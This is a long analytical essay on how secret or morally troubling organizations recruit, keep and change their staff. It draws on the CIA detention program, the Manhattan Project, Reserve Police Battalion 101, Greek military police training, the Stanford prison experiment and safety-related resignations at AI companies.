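In the model of immoral work, gradual disclosure lets an organization keep people who would have refused an honest offer. In the earlier example of a job paying 26 francs, people whose moral aversion, θ, is above 2 refuse if they know that the job's immorality score is 3. Suppose they join without knowing the score and learn it two years later, when they have lost touch with their old profession and their best alternative is worth only 11. The cutoff rises to (26 − 5 − 11) / 3, or about 3.3, so a person with a θ of 3 stays.

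Under gradual disclosure, an organization's outer members should therefore have fairly ordinary consciences, but those at the center may be very different. If people with weak moral aversion are a third more likely than others to pass each of three tests of how they react to secrets, they are about 2.4 times as likely to reach the inner circle.

### Money and loyalty

Recruiters also have to work out why someone wants to join. In *Resources and the Information Problem in Rebel Recruitment* (2005), the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein divided potential rebels into committed "investors", who will accept hardship now for a distant reward, and opportunistic "consumers", who want to be paid soon. A leader cannot easily tell them apart, because an opportunist can claim to believe in the cause. A poor group does not need to tell them apart, because it can offer only promises, which few opportunists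 accept. A group with diamonds, drug money or a rich foreign sponsor attracts many opportunists, who can crowd out committed recruits.

Weinstein developed the argument in a 2007 book, *Inside Rebellion*, which links a rebel group's wealth to indiscipline and violence against civilians. One of his wealthy groups was Renamo in Mozambique, which also abducted many of its fighters. Those fighters did not join for money, so Renamo's conduct is imperfect evidence about whom money attracts.

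A well-funded secret project would have the same problem with opportunists if it paid well. They would also threaten its secrecy, since someone who joined for money might sell what he knows. But its recruiters would decide whom to approach, so the project would not have to accept everyone who wanted the pay. It could also spend its money on equipment and keep salaries modest. Weinstein's argument would apply most strongly if the project had to grow quickly and ran out of people its founders knew.

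Leaders may also turn away capable people on purpose. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2011) presents a model in which a competent adviser is better at judging when the ruler is weak enough to betray, so an insecure ruler may prefer a mediocre one. Alexei Zakharov's 2016 model reaches a similar result because a capable subordinate can expect a post under the next ruler, while a less capable one depends on the present ruler staying in power. The weak graduates in Battalion 601 fit both models, but they fit the career-pressure explanation just as well.

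### The CIA's detention and interrogation program

Six days after the September 11, 2001, attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the CIA to capture and detain people who posed a serious terrorist threat. The agency held at least 119 people in secret prisons and used what it called enhanced interrogation techniques on at least 39 of them. These techniques included waterboarding, confinement in small boxes and sleep deprivation for up to 180 hours.

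These methods were also disputed inside the CIA. In 1988, its head of operations told the Senate that the agency rejected physical abuse as wrong and ineffective, and in October 2001 CIA policy still barred officers from encouraging the use of force in interrogations.

Most public information about the program's staff comes from the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). The committee's investigators had access to more than six million pages of CIA records. They interviewed no CIA officers, because a criminal investigation put potential witnesses in legal danger, and instead used earlier interviews by the CIA's inspector general. In *Minority Views*, Chambliss, Burr and colleagues (2014), six Republican members of the committee, object that the criminal investigation ended more than three months before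 the committee adopted the study, leaving time to call witnesses. The lack of new interviews matters for studying selection because records can show whom the CIA sent and what its files recorded about them, but seldom why a person agreed to go.

The CIA captured its first detainee, Abu Zubaydah, in March 2002 and began using enhanced interrogation techniques on him that August. It did not train any interrogators until November, when eight prospective interrogators and three prospective support staff took a one-week course. The director issued the first formal guidelines in January 2003, by which time the agency had detained 40 people. The agency had hired two psychologists to design the techniques. They came from an Air Force school that trains personnel to withstand capture, and neither had worked as an interrogator.

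In comments it sent to the committee the year before, the CIA (2014) agrees that it was unprepared. It had no trained interrogators and hardly any experience of running prisons, and it was expecting another attack. But it defends choosing the psychologists, whose experience it considers the closest available to what it wanted. It also accuses the committee of judging the whole program by its first few months.

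### The officer in charge of COBALT

The worst failure of those months happened at a prison the committee calls COBALT, which opened in September 2002 and eventually held 64 people. The officer who ran it was on his first overseas posting and had no experience with prisoners or interrogation. Colleagues had earlier recommended revoking his access to classified information because he lacked honesty, judgment and maturity. In November, he ordered guards to chain Gul Rahman, a detainee wearing only a sweatshirt, to the wall of his cell so that he had to sit on bare concrete. Rahman died, probably of hypothermia.

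Four months later, the local CIA station recommended the officer for a $2,500 award. In April 2003, the agency certified him as an interrogator and waived the practical part of the training because of his experience at COBALT. An accountability board later proposed a ten-day suspension, which the CIA's executive director overruled.

The CIA accepts that it should have put someone more experienced in charge and should have held someone formally accountable. It says that staff on site made the appointment when they were short of people, rather than a formal panel at headquarters. If so, the appointment was careless and hasty, but that is not evidence that the officer sought the job.

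### What the CIA knew about its officers

In the month Rahman died, a lawyer at the CIA's Counterterrorism Center proposed that the center's lawyers vet everyone who took part in interrogation training. The lawyer argued that only people whose records showed they were suitable could lawfully use such unusual measures. Jose Rodriguez, who headed the center, refused, replying, "It is simply not your job."

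The Senate Intelligence Committee found no sign that the vetting took place. It identified officers and contractors whose records should have raised doubts about employing them at all. Some had histories of violence or of abusing others, and some had conducted improper interrogations, had trouble controlling their anger at work, or had reportedly admitted to sexual assault. The committee says that in nearly all cases the CIA had this information before it gave them the job.

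The CIA concedes that it should have excluded some of these officers, but it denies that managers routinely and knowingly sent unsuitable people. It describes the vast majority of the staff as solid performers and says some of those with problems had rare skills, such as speaking regional languages. It also says that much of the damaging information never reached the senior managers who made the assignments.

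Both accounts can be true, because an agency can hold information that its managers have not seen. Vetting would have given the managers those files. The CIA's recommendations after the study included finding better ways to use relevant information when selecting officers for sensitive posts, which is close to what the lawyer had asked for a decade earlier.

In one case, managers did know. Late in 2002, interrogators at another prison, which the committee calls BLUE, concluded that a detainee named Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri was cooperating, and they advised against resuming the enhanced techniques. Officers at headquarters disagreed and decided to send an officer who had no training as an interrogator. They did so over the objections of the head of the group that managed the program, who had heard that the officer was overconfident and had a temper. The group head later told the inspector general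 he believed management thought the interrogators were too lenient and had sent this officer to "fix" the situation.

The new officer threatened al-Nashiri with a pistol and a cordless drill. The CIA does not dispute this, and reprimanded and suspended him. The evidence for other allegations is weaker. Chambliss and colleagues point out that an earlier version of the study presented them as fact, although the inspector general had found them disputed or too ambiguous to settle. The committee then changed the wording.

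If the head of the group was right, managers deliberately chose someone who would continue over people who wanted to stop.

### The staff who objected

The program's own staff raised many of the objections to it. During Abu Zubaydah's interrogation in August 2002, staff at the prison wrote in one message that several members of the team were profoundly affected, some to the point of tears. In another, they predicted that two or three people would ask for a transfer if the methods continued. The team also told headquarters that Abu Zubaydah was very unlikely to have the information it wanted, but headquarters ordered them to continue. When they reported that they were approaching the legal limit, Rodriguez told them to keep such speculation out of written messages.

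The most surprising objector was the CIA's chief of interrogations. He had taken part in interrogation training in Latin America in the 1980s, and the inspector general had recommended a reprimand for his use of improper techniques, so a manager looking for someone without scruples might have picked him. Yet in January 2003, when he saw a plan to resume the enhanced techniques on al-Nashiri, he told colleagues that he would have nothing more to do with the program and would soon retire. He called it a train wreck waiting to happen. He also drafted a message warning that more pressure could push al-Nashiri "over the edge psychologically". Headquarters seems never to have sent the message, and it approved the plan.

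His motives may have been mixed. He was not approved to use the waterboard, and one CIA doctor thought this explained his dislike of it. He did not resign immediately. The CIA said it removed its lead interrogator of important detainees, apparently the same man, in July 2003 for placing a wooden dowel behind a detainee's knees. He may have objected only to coercion he considered excessive or pointless. His record would have been a good reason to reject him, but it did not predict that he would protest.

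Nobody knows how many of the staff shared these doubts. The Senate Intelligence Committee says officers regularly questioned whether the techniques worked and were regularly overridden by managers. Chambliss and colleagues reply that three CIA directors believed the techniques were effective. The CIA says a number of officers who had seen how detainees initially behaved thought milder methods would not have produced information in time. The staff disagreed among themselves, so the program was not staffed only by people who were indifferent to what it did.

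### Self-selection, carelessness or haste

Haste explains much of what happened in 2002, but some problems continued after the program had rules and a training course. The CIA says the problems had largely faded by then, and cites a 2005 audit in which its inspector general judged the prisons' operation effective overall. In April 2005, however, the chief of another prison, BLACK, complained that headquarters was sending problem officers, complete beginners or "whomever seems to be willing and able to deploy at any given time". Two months later, a CIA manager who knew the background of the officer with the drill approved him for contract work, on the grounds that no other contractor with the right skills was available.

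Carelessness is the best-supported explanation, since Rodriguez rejected a specific proposal for vetting and the agency's files already held most of the damaging information. But the published documents do not show that the program had a higher proportion of troubled officers than the rest of the CIA. Outsiders cannot make that comparison because the censors removed both the number of officers with bad records and the total number who took part, and neither side gives a comparable figure for the whole agency.

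The evidence for self-selection is indirect. The CIA itself says that a shortage of people "able and willing to participate in the program" was a huge challenge. Much of that was a shortage of ability, especially in languages, and the invasion of Iraq made it worse. But some people were able and unwilling. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the FBI and the Defense Department limited their part in the interrogations because of the coercive methods and secret prisons, which cost the program expert staff. (Chambliss and colleagues reject the wider finding that the CIA impeded other agencies.)

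Those who did take part had several possible reasons. Chambliss and colleagues describe a workforce that the attacks had traumatized but also galvanized, which suggests that many believed in the purpose. Money attracted others. A CIA doctor reported that the two psychologists earned $1,800 a day, four times as much as interrogators who were not approved to use the waterboard. The company they founded received $81 million, and by 2008 contractors made up 85% of the unit that ran the program. So many employees across the CIA resigned and came back as better-paid contractors that in 2007 the agency imposed an 18-month wait before they could return. This seems to fit Weinstein's argument, but someone who does the same job for a higher salary may still be committed to it.

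Self-selection can also prevent careful selection by leaving too few suitable volunteers. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 qualified officers, 100 have troubling records. If 15% of those 100 are willing to join a program like this one, but only 5% of the other 900, the program has 60 volunteers, 15 of them with troubling records. Filling 50 posts at random would bring in about a dozen of the 15. Even perfect vetting would still admit five, because only 45 volunteers have clean records. To exclude those five, managers would have to leave five posts empty and hold fewer prisoners.

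## Attrition: who leaves, who stays and who cannot leave

CIA officers who objected to the interrogation program could resign or protest, and several protested. The economist Albert Hirschman examined this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how people respond when an organization gets worse. He called leaving *exit* and complaining in the hope of changing things *voice*. He worried that exit can weaken voice.

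### Exit, voice and loyalty

Hirschman's argument began with a puzzle in Nigeria, where the railways performed badly even though they competed with trucks. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts that the customers most likely to complain were businesses with cargo to ship, and they quickly switched to trucks. The government owned and subsidized the railways, so the managers could ignore the lost revenue, and the customers who might have pressed them to improve had gone. Hirschman thought public schools could suffer in the same way if the parents who cared most about quality moved their children to private ones.

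Similarly, in a contested organization, the employees who mind its conduct most would resign early and take their complaints with them. This depends on their having somewhere to go and on managers being able to do without them. A physicist whom a laboratory needs can use the threat of leaving to get his way. Robert Bacher did this when he joined Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. He opposed a plan to put its scientists under military command. According to *“Military laboratory” evolves into academic outpost*, he agreed to lead a division and at the same time submitted a resignation that would take effect if the army militarized the laboratory, which it never did.

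*Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, by Beard, Macher and Mayo, shows that in theory more competition could either raise or lower the number of complaints, but its data on local telephone service considerably support Hirschman's conjecture about customers. Changing jobs is a much bigger step than changing telephone companies, though, so employees may complain for longer before they leave.

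*Loyalty*, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that makes people put off leaving and try voice first. He saw that it could trap them, because someone who believes that the organization will do even more harm without him, and that he will suffer from it wherever he works, has more reason to stay as things get worse.

### Evaporative cooling

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the dangers of AI, argues in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007) that when a scandal or a failed prediction shakes a group, its skeptics leave first. The average member is then more extreme than before, even if nobody has changed their mind. The views of those who remain then shift too, because they hear arguments from only one side. He named the effect after a method physicists use to cool a gas, in which they let the fastest atoms escape so that the rest have less energy on average.

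One of Yudkowsky's examples is the split among the novelist Ayn Rand's followers after her affair with Nathaniel Branden became known. Her strongest believers stayed, and he reports that they became more fanatical. He advises groups to tolerate dissenters well past the point where expelling them seems justified, because once the most extreme dissenter has gone, someone more moderate becomes the oddball.

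One of Yudkowsky's main examples, the 1956 book *When Prophecy Fails*, has not held up. It describes a group whose leader, Dorothy Martin, had promised that flying saucers would rescue them from a flood. In the book, the failed prophecy made the group more fervent, and Yudkowsky suggested that this might be because skeptics had left. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, finds that Martin recanted, the group broke up and its attempts to win converts stopped. If so, there was no growing fervor to explain. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post had already quoted a 2011 *Slate* article reporting that no later study of failed prophecies had found a surge in recruiting either.

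The mechanism could still work elsewhere, but its effect might be easier to find among the most doubtful employees than in the average. Suppose that employees' doubts about a project follow a bell curve and that the most doubtful tenth resign. The average level of doubt falls by only about 0.2 standard deviations, which a staff survey might not detect. But if only that tenth would have refused a dangerous order, nobody who would refuse is left. Departures can therefore matter a great deal for safety without making the typical employee noticeably more extreme.

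In practice some doubters stay. If 30% of them leave each year, compared with 10% of everyone else, and the organization hires no replacements, their share of the staff falls from 10% to 5% in three years. Their relative pass rate, the share of doubters who remain divided by the share of everyone else who remains, is then a little under 0.5. The oil company's records showed no such difference between leavers and stayers, but they covered personality, not what employees thought of the company's conduct.

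### Joining the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs, is a better-documented case because many of its scientists later explained why they joined and stayed.

Most of the Manhattan Project's workers did not know what they were making. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Spotlight*, an article on why people joined, quotes Bill Wilcox, who asked at his job interview what he would be working on and learned only that it was secret. Many people came for the wages. Others, including a woman whose brother had died at Pearl Harbor, wanted to help win the war. James Forde, who washed test tubes at a laboratory in New York, found out what he had been working on from a newspaper headline about the bombing of Japan.

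Recruiters could tell scientists more, though not always much. Glenn Seaborg told his recruits that the work was more important than the discovery of electricity and that he would explain once they arrived, which nearly always worked. Curiosity and personal loyalty also drew some scientists. Robert Christy said he would have followed J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, more or less to the ends of the earth. Those who knew about the bomb, especially refugees from the Nazis, also feared that Germany would build one first.

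People left the project in enormous numbers. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used an internal personnel report to show that the project hired about 610,000 people by the end of 1946, although it never employed many more than 125,000 at once. At Hanford, where the project made plutonium, construction crews had an average turnover of 20% a month, and three workers resigned for every one the managers dismissed. Those who resigned gave these reasons:

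| Reason for resigning | Share |
|---|---|
| Own illness | 26% |
| Moving elsewhere | 19% |
| Another job | 14% |
| Illness in the family | 13% |
| Working conditions | 13% |
| Living conditions | 7% |
| Military service | 6% |
| Wages | 2% |

The shares add up to 100%, so none is left for moral objections. Construction workers who did not know they were helping to build a bomb could hardly resign over it. Secrecy therefore prevented almost everyone at Hanford from leaving over the purpose of the work, although it did not slow ordinary turnover.

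### Joseph Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, knew the project's purpose from the start. He had worked out in early 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible and hated the idea. After Germany overran Poland, he decided the only way to stop Hitler from using such a weapon was to have one too, and he proposed the research to James Chadwick, the head of his laboratory in Liverpool. Both men later joined the British team at Los Alamos.

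*Rotblat Account*, an extract from Rotblat's 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, describes a dinner at Chadwick's house in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Russians were then dying every day in the war against Germany, and Rotblat felt that he was betraying an ally. He admitted that he might not be quoting Groves exactly. In the version he told in 1989, in the museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, subduing the Russians was one purpose of the project rather than the real one.

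The remark shook Rotblat, but he stayed for another nine months. Then Chadwick told him that the Germans were not working on a bomb. This removed his reason for being at Los Alamos, and he asked to leave. Rotblat dated the news to October 1944. His interviewer doubted this, because the Allied mission did not find direct evidence that there was no German bomb project until later that year, but Rotblat was sure of the date and thought that intelligence officers had known earlier.

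Chadwick took Rotblat's request to the laboratory's intelligence chief, who produced a file accusing Rotblat of being a spy. According to the file, he planned to return to England and then parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Agents had followed him on trips to Santa Fe, where, with Chadwick's permission but against security rules, he had been meeting a young woman in distress. They had also invented conversations, which Rotblat was able to prove false because the agents had dated them.

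The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was going. According to an account published by The New York Review of Books, security officials threatened to arrest him if he did. He and Chadwick agreed to say he was leaving because he was worried about his wife, whom he had last seen in Poland. His colleagues gave him a farewell party without learning the real reason. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, and the box of his research notes and letters disappeared on the way.

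Holdren's obituary, *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. The cover story is a reason for some caution, because anyone who read only the official explanation would have thought Rotblat left for family reasons. He wrote an essay about his departure 40 years later, but other objectors may have left just as quietly and never written about it. Even if there were several more, they were a tiny fraction of the scientists who had joined out of fear of Germany.

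### Why the other scientists stayed

Rotblat wondered why so few others left once that fear had gone. The order to keep quiet prevented him from asking them at the time, so he relied on conversations from before he announced his decision or long afterward. Among colleagues with a social conscience, the most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. They thought the debate about its use could wait until after the test. Others expected it to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Most scientists, he wrote, "were not bothered by moral scruples" and left it to others to decide how to use their work.

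Habit and hurry are probably also reasons people stay. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that the physicist Richard Feynman was asked late in life how he felt about his part in the Manhattan Project. He said that in the race against the clock he had forgotten to think about why he had joined.

Robert Wilson, who led the research division at Los Alamos, remembered another reason for continuing the work. In early 1945 he put up notices for a meeting about the impact of the bomb. Oppenheimer warned him that it would get him into trouble with the security officers, but came anyway and dominated the discussion. Wilson recalls in the museum's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview* that about 20 people debated why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. Oppenheimer pointed out that governments would soon meet in San Francisco to found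 the United Nations. The group reasoned that if the governments met without knowing about the bomb, they would plan a peace that could not last, and the army might try to keep the weapon secret even after the war. The objectors therefore concluded that they should finish the bomb and demonstrate it. Wilson later called this reasoning a rationalization.

Rotblat's claim that most scientists had no scruples fits the project's Chicago laboratory less well. In July 1945 its managers polled 150 of the staff on how to use the bomb against Japan. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reports that only 23 of them, or 15%, chose whatever use the military thought most effective. The most popular option, with 46%, was a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. The poll shows that most of the staff had a view of their own, but it is not evidence of mass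 opposition, because the wording of the most popular option was vague enough to cover an attack on a real target.

The same month, Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago asked President Truman to hold back (*A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard, 1945). According to WGBH, a public broadcaster, Groves had the petition classified and made sure that the president did not see it.

Chicago and Los Alamos had recruited similar people, often from the same universities. Byers points out that the Chicago laboratory had solved its main problems by then and its work had slowed, while Los Alamos was racing to assemble the weapons. Scientists in Chicago held seminars on the future of atomic energy, although the army had ordered them to meet only in twos and threes. The contrast suggests that how openly staff object depends partly on whether they have time to think and someone to talk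 to.

### What keeps objectors in

In the model of immoral work, a cost of leaving keeps people in a job just as a worse alternative would. If leaving costs k for each hour a person would otherwise have worked, they stay when their moral aversion is below (w − c − u + k) / I. In the earlier example of a 26-franc job with an immorality score of 3, a cost of 6 francs an hour raises this cutoff from 2 to 4, so people whose aversion is between 2 and 4 stay in a job they would turn down if it were offered to them now.

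Leaving an organization can cost people money. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who no longer trusted OpenAI to develop advanced AI responsibly, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. After the article came out, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares and released former employees from the promise.

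Employees could still leave under these agreements, but they could lose their shares if they refused to sign or spoke out. Rotblat faced the same bargain, with the threat of arrest instead of lost money. In both cases, the colleagues who stayed had no way to learn that someone had left on principle. Hirschman worried that exit would remove voice from an organization, and a duty of confidentiality also prevents people who leave from explaining why.

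Secrecy adds legal danger, because a person who reports a covert program may have to reveal classified information and perhaps confess to taking part in it. Even asking to leave can look like disloyalty, as Rotblat's file shows. An official history of security at Los Alamos, published by OSTI, describes how officers censored the mail, monitored some telephone calls and, until the fall of 1944, let residents leave the area only in emergencies. Few people living under such restrictions could discreetly look for another job.

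Other ties are personal. Rotblat knew that his departure would embarrass his friend Chadwick, who had to deal with the Americans. A scientist devoted to Oppenheimer was unlikely to abandon him in the last year of the work. People who believe that staying limits the harm can also keep believing it after each disappointment, because each one gives them something more to prevent. This belief isn't always an excuse, since the Chicago scientists could write their petition only because they were still there.

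For these reasons, secrecy can slow attrition among those who object. This works against evaporative cooling, because the doubters' share of the staff does not fall if they leave no faster than anyone else. A secret organization may therefore have more unwilling people than an open one with the same mission. Their influence depends on whether they dare to speak up. If they all hide their doubts, each may conclude that he is the only doubter, and the organization will run much as if they had left.

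### Departures from AI companies

AI companies keep many technical secrets, but what they are trying to build is public, and their employees can resign. Some have resigned over military work. About a dozen people left Google in 2018 over Project Maven, a contract to help the US Defense Department analyze drone footage. Several thousand others stayed and signed a letter against it, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In March 2026, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned over the company's agreement with the Defense Department.

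More of the public departures have concerned safety. In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, where they co-led the team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Leike said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

The most widely noticed departure came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that he had earlier left OpenAI for Anthropic and was now leaving the industry. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he wrote that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as responsible. By his account, the company as a whole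 believed it could limit harm by staying in the race.

Coxon's exit was also a very effective use of voice, whereas Rotblat said nothing publicly when he left Los Alamos in 1944. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that Senator Bernie Sanders, who agreed with him, promised a bill to pause AI development. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge of public attention to AI risks in the following days, which grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown.

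Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly backed Coxon's warning, which the remaining employees should have dismissed if evaporative cooling were far advanced there. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the more senior AI developers' employees are, the more worried they tend to be. Nolan also reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. Many worried people had evidently stayed and felt free to say so. This is weaker evidence about the average employee, because people who sign letters or post in support of a colleague are also self-selected.

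Resignations alone show little about the staff who remain. If ten people resigned over safety from a company of 1,000, the headlines would be the same whether 500 employees or only 20, including those ten, had been worried. With 500, the worried share of the staff would barely fall, from 50% to 49.5%. With 20, it would fall from 2% to 1%, and the company would lose half of its internal critics.

Retention figures provide only limited evidence of evaporative cooling. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80% of its employees for at least two years and OpenAI 67%, and that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse. This is consistent with people who worry about safety gathering at the company with the more cautious reputation, as Coxon's first move might suggest. But Anthropic's fast growth and rising share value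 could also explain it, and the figures do not include people's reasons for staying or leaving. To measure evaporative cooling, a company would have to ask new employees about their concerns, keep the answers, and several years later compare those who left with those who stayed.

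## Moral disengagement: whether staff are selected or changed

Resignations change a staff by removing people, but a job can also change the people who stay. Personnel records show who resigned, but they rarely show that an employee has become willing to do something he would once have refused. He may not have noticed the change himself. Moral disengagement could explain such a change, but people could also have been morally disengaged before they joined.

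### Bandura's eight mechanisms

Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford University, developed the theory of moral disengagement to explain why people with ordinary moral standards sometimes do terrible things. In his theory, people mostly behave well because they would think badly of themselves otherwise. But they reproach themselves only if they see that what they are doing is wrong, that they are responsible for it, that it does damage and that the victim does not deserve it. Bandura described eight ways people avoid these thoughts, which allow them to harm others without giving up their principles.

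The examples in the table are remarks that an employee might make in an invented laboratory that secretly produces poisons for a security service.

| Mechanism | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | The harm serves a worthy cause | "Without us, the country would fall." |
| Euphemistic labeling | Mild words hide the harm | "We deliver product to the client." |
| Advantageous comparison | Someone else's conduct is worse | "The enemy gasses whole villages." |
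| Displacement of responsibility | An authority is to blame | "The colonel decides where it goes." |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Too many people take part for anyone to feel responsible | "I only purify one ingredient." |
| Disregard or distortion of consequences | The damage is unseen or played down | "For all I know, it's still in a warehouse." |
| Dehumanization | The victims are less than human | "They're animals." |
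| Attribution of blame | The victims brought it on themselves | "They knew the risks when they joined the rebels." |

Secrecy makes several forms of moral disengagement easier. When managers divide the work so that nobody knows too much, they also give each employee a reason to feel that his part is harmless. Project Coast's scientists at Roodeplaat went further and agreed among themselves not to ask who would be poisoned.

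In a secret workplace, some of these remarks may also be true. A technician who says he does not know where the product goes may have no way to find out. He is morally disengaging only if he uses his ignorance to avoid a question he could have asked.

Experimental evidence suggests that such ways of thinking can change what people do. As Zimbardo recounts in *Philip Zimbardo’s Response to Recent Criticisms of the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2018), Bandura had college students punish other students' errors with what they believed were electric shocks. The students giving the shocks chose the strongest ones when they had heard the others called "animals". The label came from the researchers, so the students' own prejudices cannot explain the difference.

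### Moral disengagement as a personal tendency

People also differ in how readily they think this way. In *Why Employees Do Bad Things* (2012), Moore, Detert and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure this tendency. In its shortest version, people rate how far they agree with eight statements, one for each mechanism. One statement is that people should not be held accountable for questionable acts that an authority figure told them to do. Employees with higher scores behaved less ethically, according to themselves, their supervisors and their coworkers. The scores improved predictions of such behavior even after the researchers allowed for related traits.

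In a 2022 meta-analysis, Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues combined the results of many earlier studies of moral disengagement at work. They found that moral disengagement was associated with more misconduct. It was also related to both people's personalities and their working environments, as one would expect if selection and socialization both matter.

Correlations like these cannot show how much selection and change each matter. The misconduct may also have come before the moral disengagement, since someone who has broken a rule has a reason to look for an excuse.

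### Reserve Police Battalion 101

The main alternative to self-selection is that ordinary people will do terrible work if an organization orders them to do it, trains them and makes the work routine. The most famous evidence for the power of orders is Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s. His volunteers were told that they were giving another man electric shocks as part of a memory study. *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* reports that in the baseline version all of them were willing to give 300 volts, and 65% continued to the maximum of 450. But Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, cites later research showing that many participants doubted the shocks were real.

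The men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 could have no such doubts. On July 13, 1942, the battalion entered the Polish village of Józefów with orders to shoot most of its Jewish inhabitants, and it killed about 1,500 people. The historian Christopher Browning reconstructed the massacre in *Ordinary Men* (1992), mainly from the postwar interrogations of 210 of the battalion's roughly 500 men. Most were middle-aged reservists from the Hamburg area, too old for the army. The men had neither volunteered nor been picked for this task.

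Before the killing began, the commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. Only about a dozen stepped forward. Others dropped out later by hiding or asking for different duties, but Browning estimates that at least 80% of the men assigned to shoot continued. Fear of punishment explains this poorly, because Browning knew of no documented case in which a German suffered severely for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. He puts more weight on conformity, since a man who stepped out looked weak and left the shooting to his comrades.

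Browning also argues that the men grew used to killing. After Józefów they took part in more shootings and in deportations to the Treblinka death camp, and most found the work easier than on the first day. By then the men were also partly selecting themselves. When officers needed small squads to hunt for Jews in hiding, they could usually find enough volunteers, so the killing fell more often to eager men while reluctant ones could stay away.

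The battalion is strong evidence that an organization does not need unusual recruits to commit mass murder, but weaker evidence that the job changed the men's values. The men had lived under Nazi rule for nine years, and about a quarter of the rank and file in Browning's sample belonged to the Nazi Party. In *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), the political scientist Daniel Goldhagen argued that men in the same battalion killed because they shared a murderous antisemitism common in Germany. If he was right, neither selection nor the job was needed to produce willing killers, because such men were already common among potential recruits. Browning's account of the men's distress at Józefów counts against his argument, although it relies on the testimony of suspects who had good reason to exaggerate their reluctance.

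### How Greece's military police trained torturers

Battalion 101 had little preparation for what it did. By contrast, the military police of the dictatorship that ruled Greece from 1967 to 1974 trained some of their conscripts to torture. The psychologist Mika Haritos-Fatouros examined the court testimony of 21 of these men and interviewed 16 of them.

The training led recruits to torture in small steps. Instructors beat and humiliated them, so violence became a normal part of the day, and lectured them about communists and other enemies of the state. The recruits then carried food to prisoners, watched others torture them and joined in group beatings before they tortured anyone themselves. They learned to call a beating with fists a "tea party" and one with clubs a "tea party with toast". They also had privileges that other conscripts lacked.

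Haritos-Fatouros found no sign that the men had been sadistic or abusive before their service. They were conscripts and had not applied for the work, so self-selection is much less likely than in a volunteer force. But the military police had chosen them from a larger group, partly for their strength and their anticommunist politics. She also studied only men who had ended up in the force. If the instructors dropped recruits who could not bring themselves to hit a prisoner, they were selecting torturers as well as training them, and interviews with those who passed cannot show how much selection and training each contributed.

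### The Stanford prison experiment and its volunteers

In August 1971, Philip Zimbardo and his colleagues tried to test whether a situation could make normal people cruel. They advertised for male students to take part in "a psychological study of prison life" for $15 a day. From 75 applicants they picked 24 who seemed especially stable and mature, and randomly assigned them to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison in a Stanford basement. Several guards became so abusive, and several prisoners so distressed, that Zimbardo stopped the planned two-week study after six days. He concluded that the situation had led good people to do evil.

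Random assignment makes it unlikely that the guards behaved differently from the prisoners because they were different kinds of people. But the volunteers as a group may not have been typical of young men, since they had all answered the same advertisement.

In *Let's Go Directly to Jail!*, an early version of *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment* (2007), Carnahan and McFarland tested whether the wording of the Stanford advertisement attracted unusual people. In 2004 they advertised in student newspapers in Kentucky and Tennessee, offering an inflation-adjusted $70 a day. Half of the newspapers ran the original wording, and the others left out the words "of prison life". They excluded applicants who reported mental health problems or antisocial behavior, in themselves or their families, and then compared 30 volunteers for the prison study with 61 for the general one.

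The table gives their average answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column shows the published test results, roughly converted into standard deviations.

| Trait | Prison study | General study | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 3.20 | 2.52 | 0.9 |
| Social dominance (support for some groups ruling others) | 2.57 | 2.04 | 0.7 |
| Narcissism | 3.67 | 3.29 | 0.7 |
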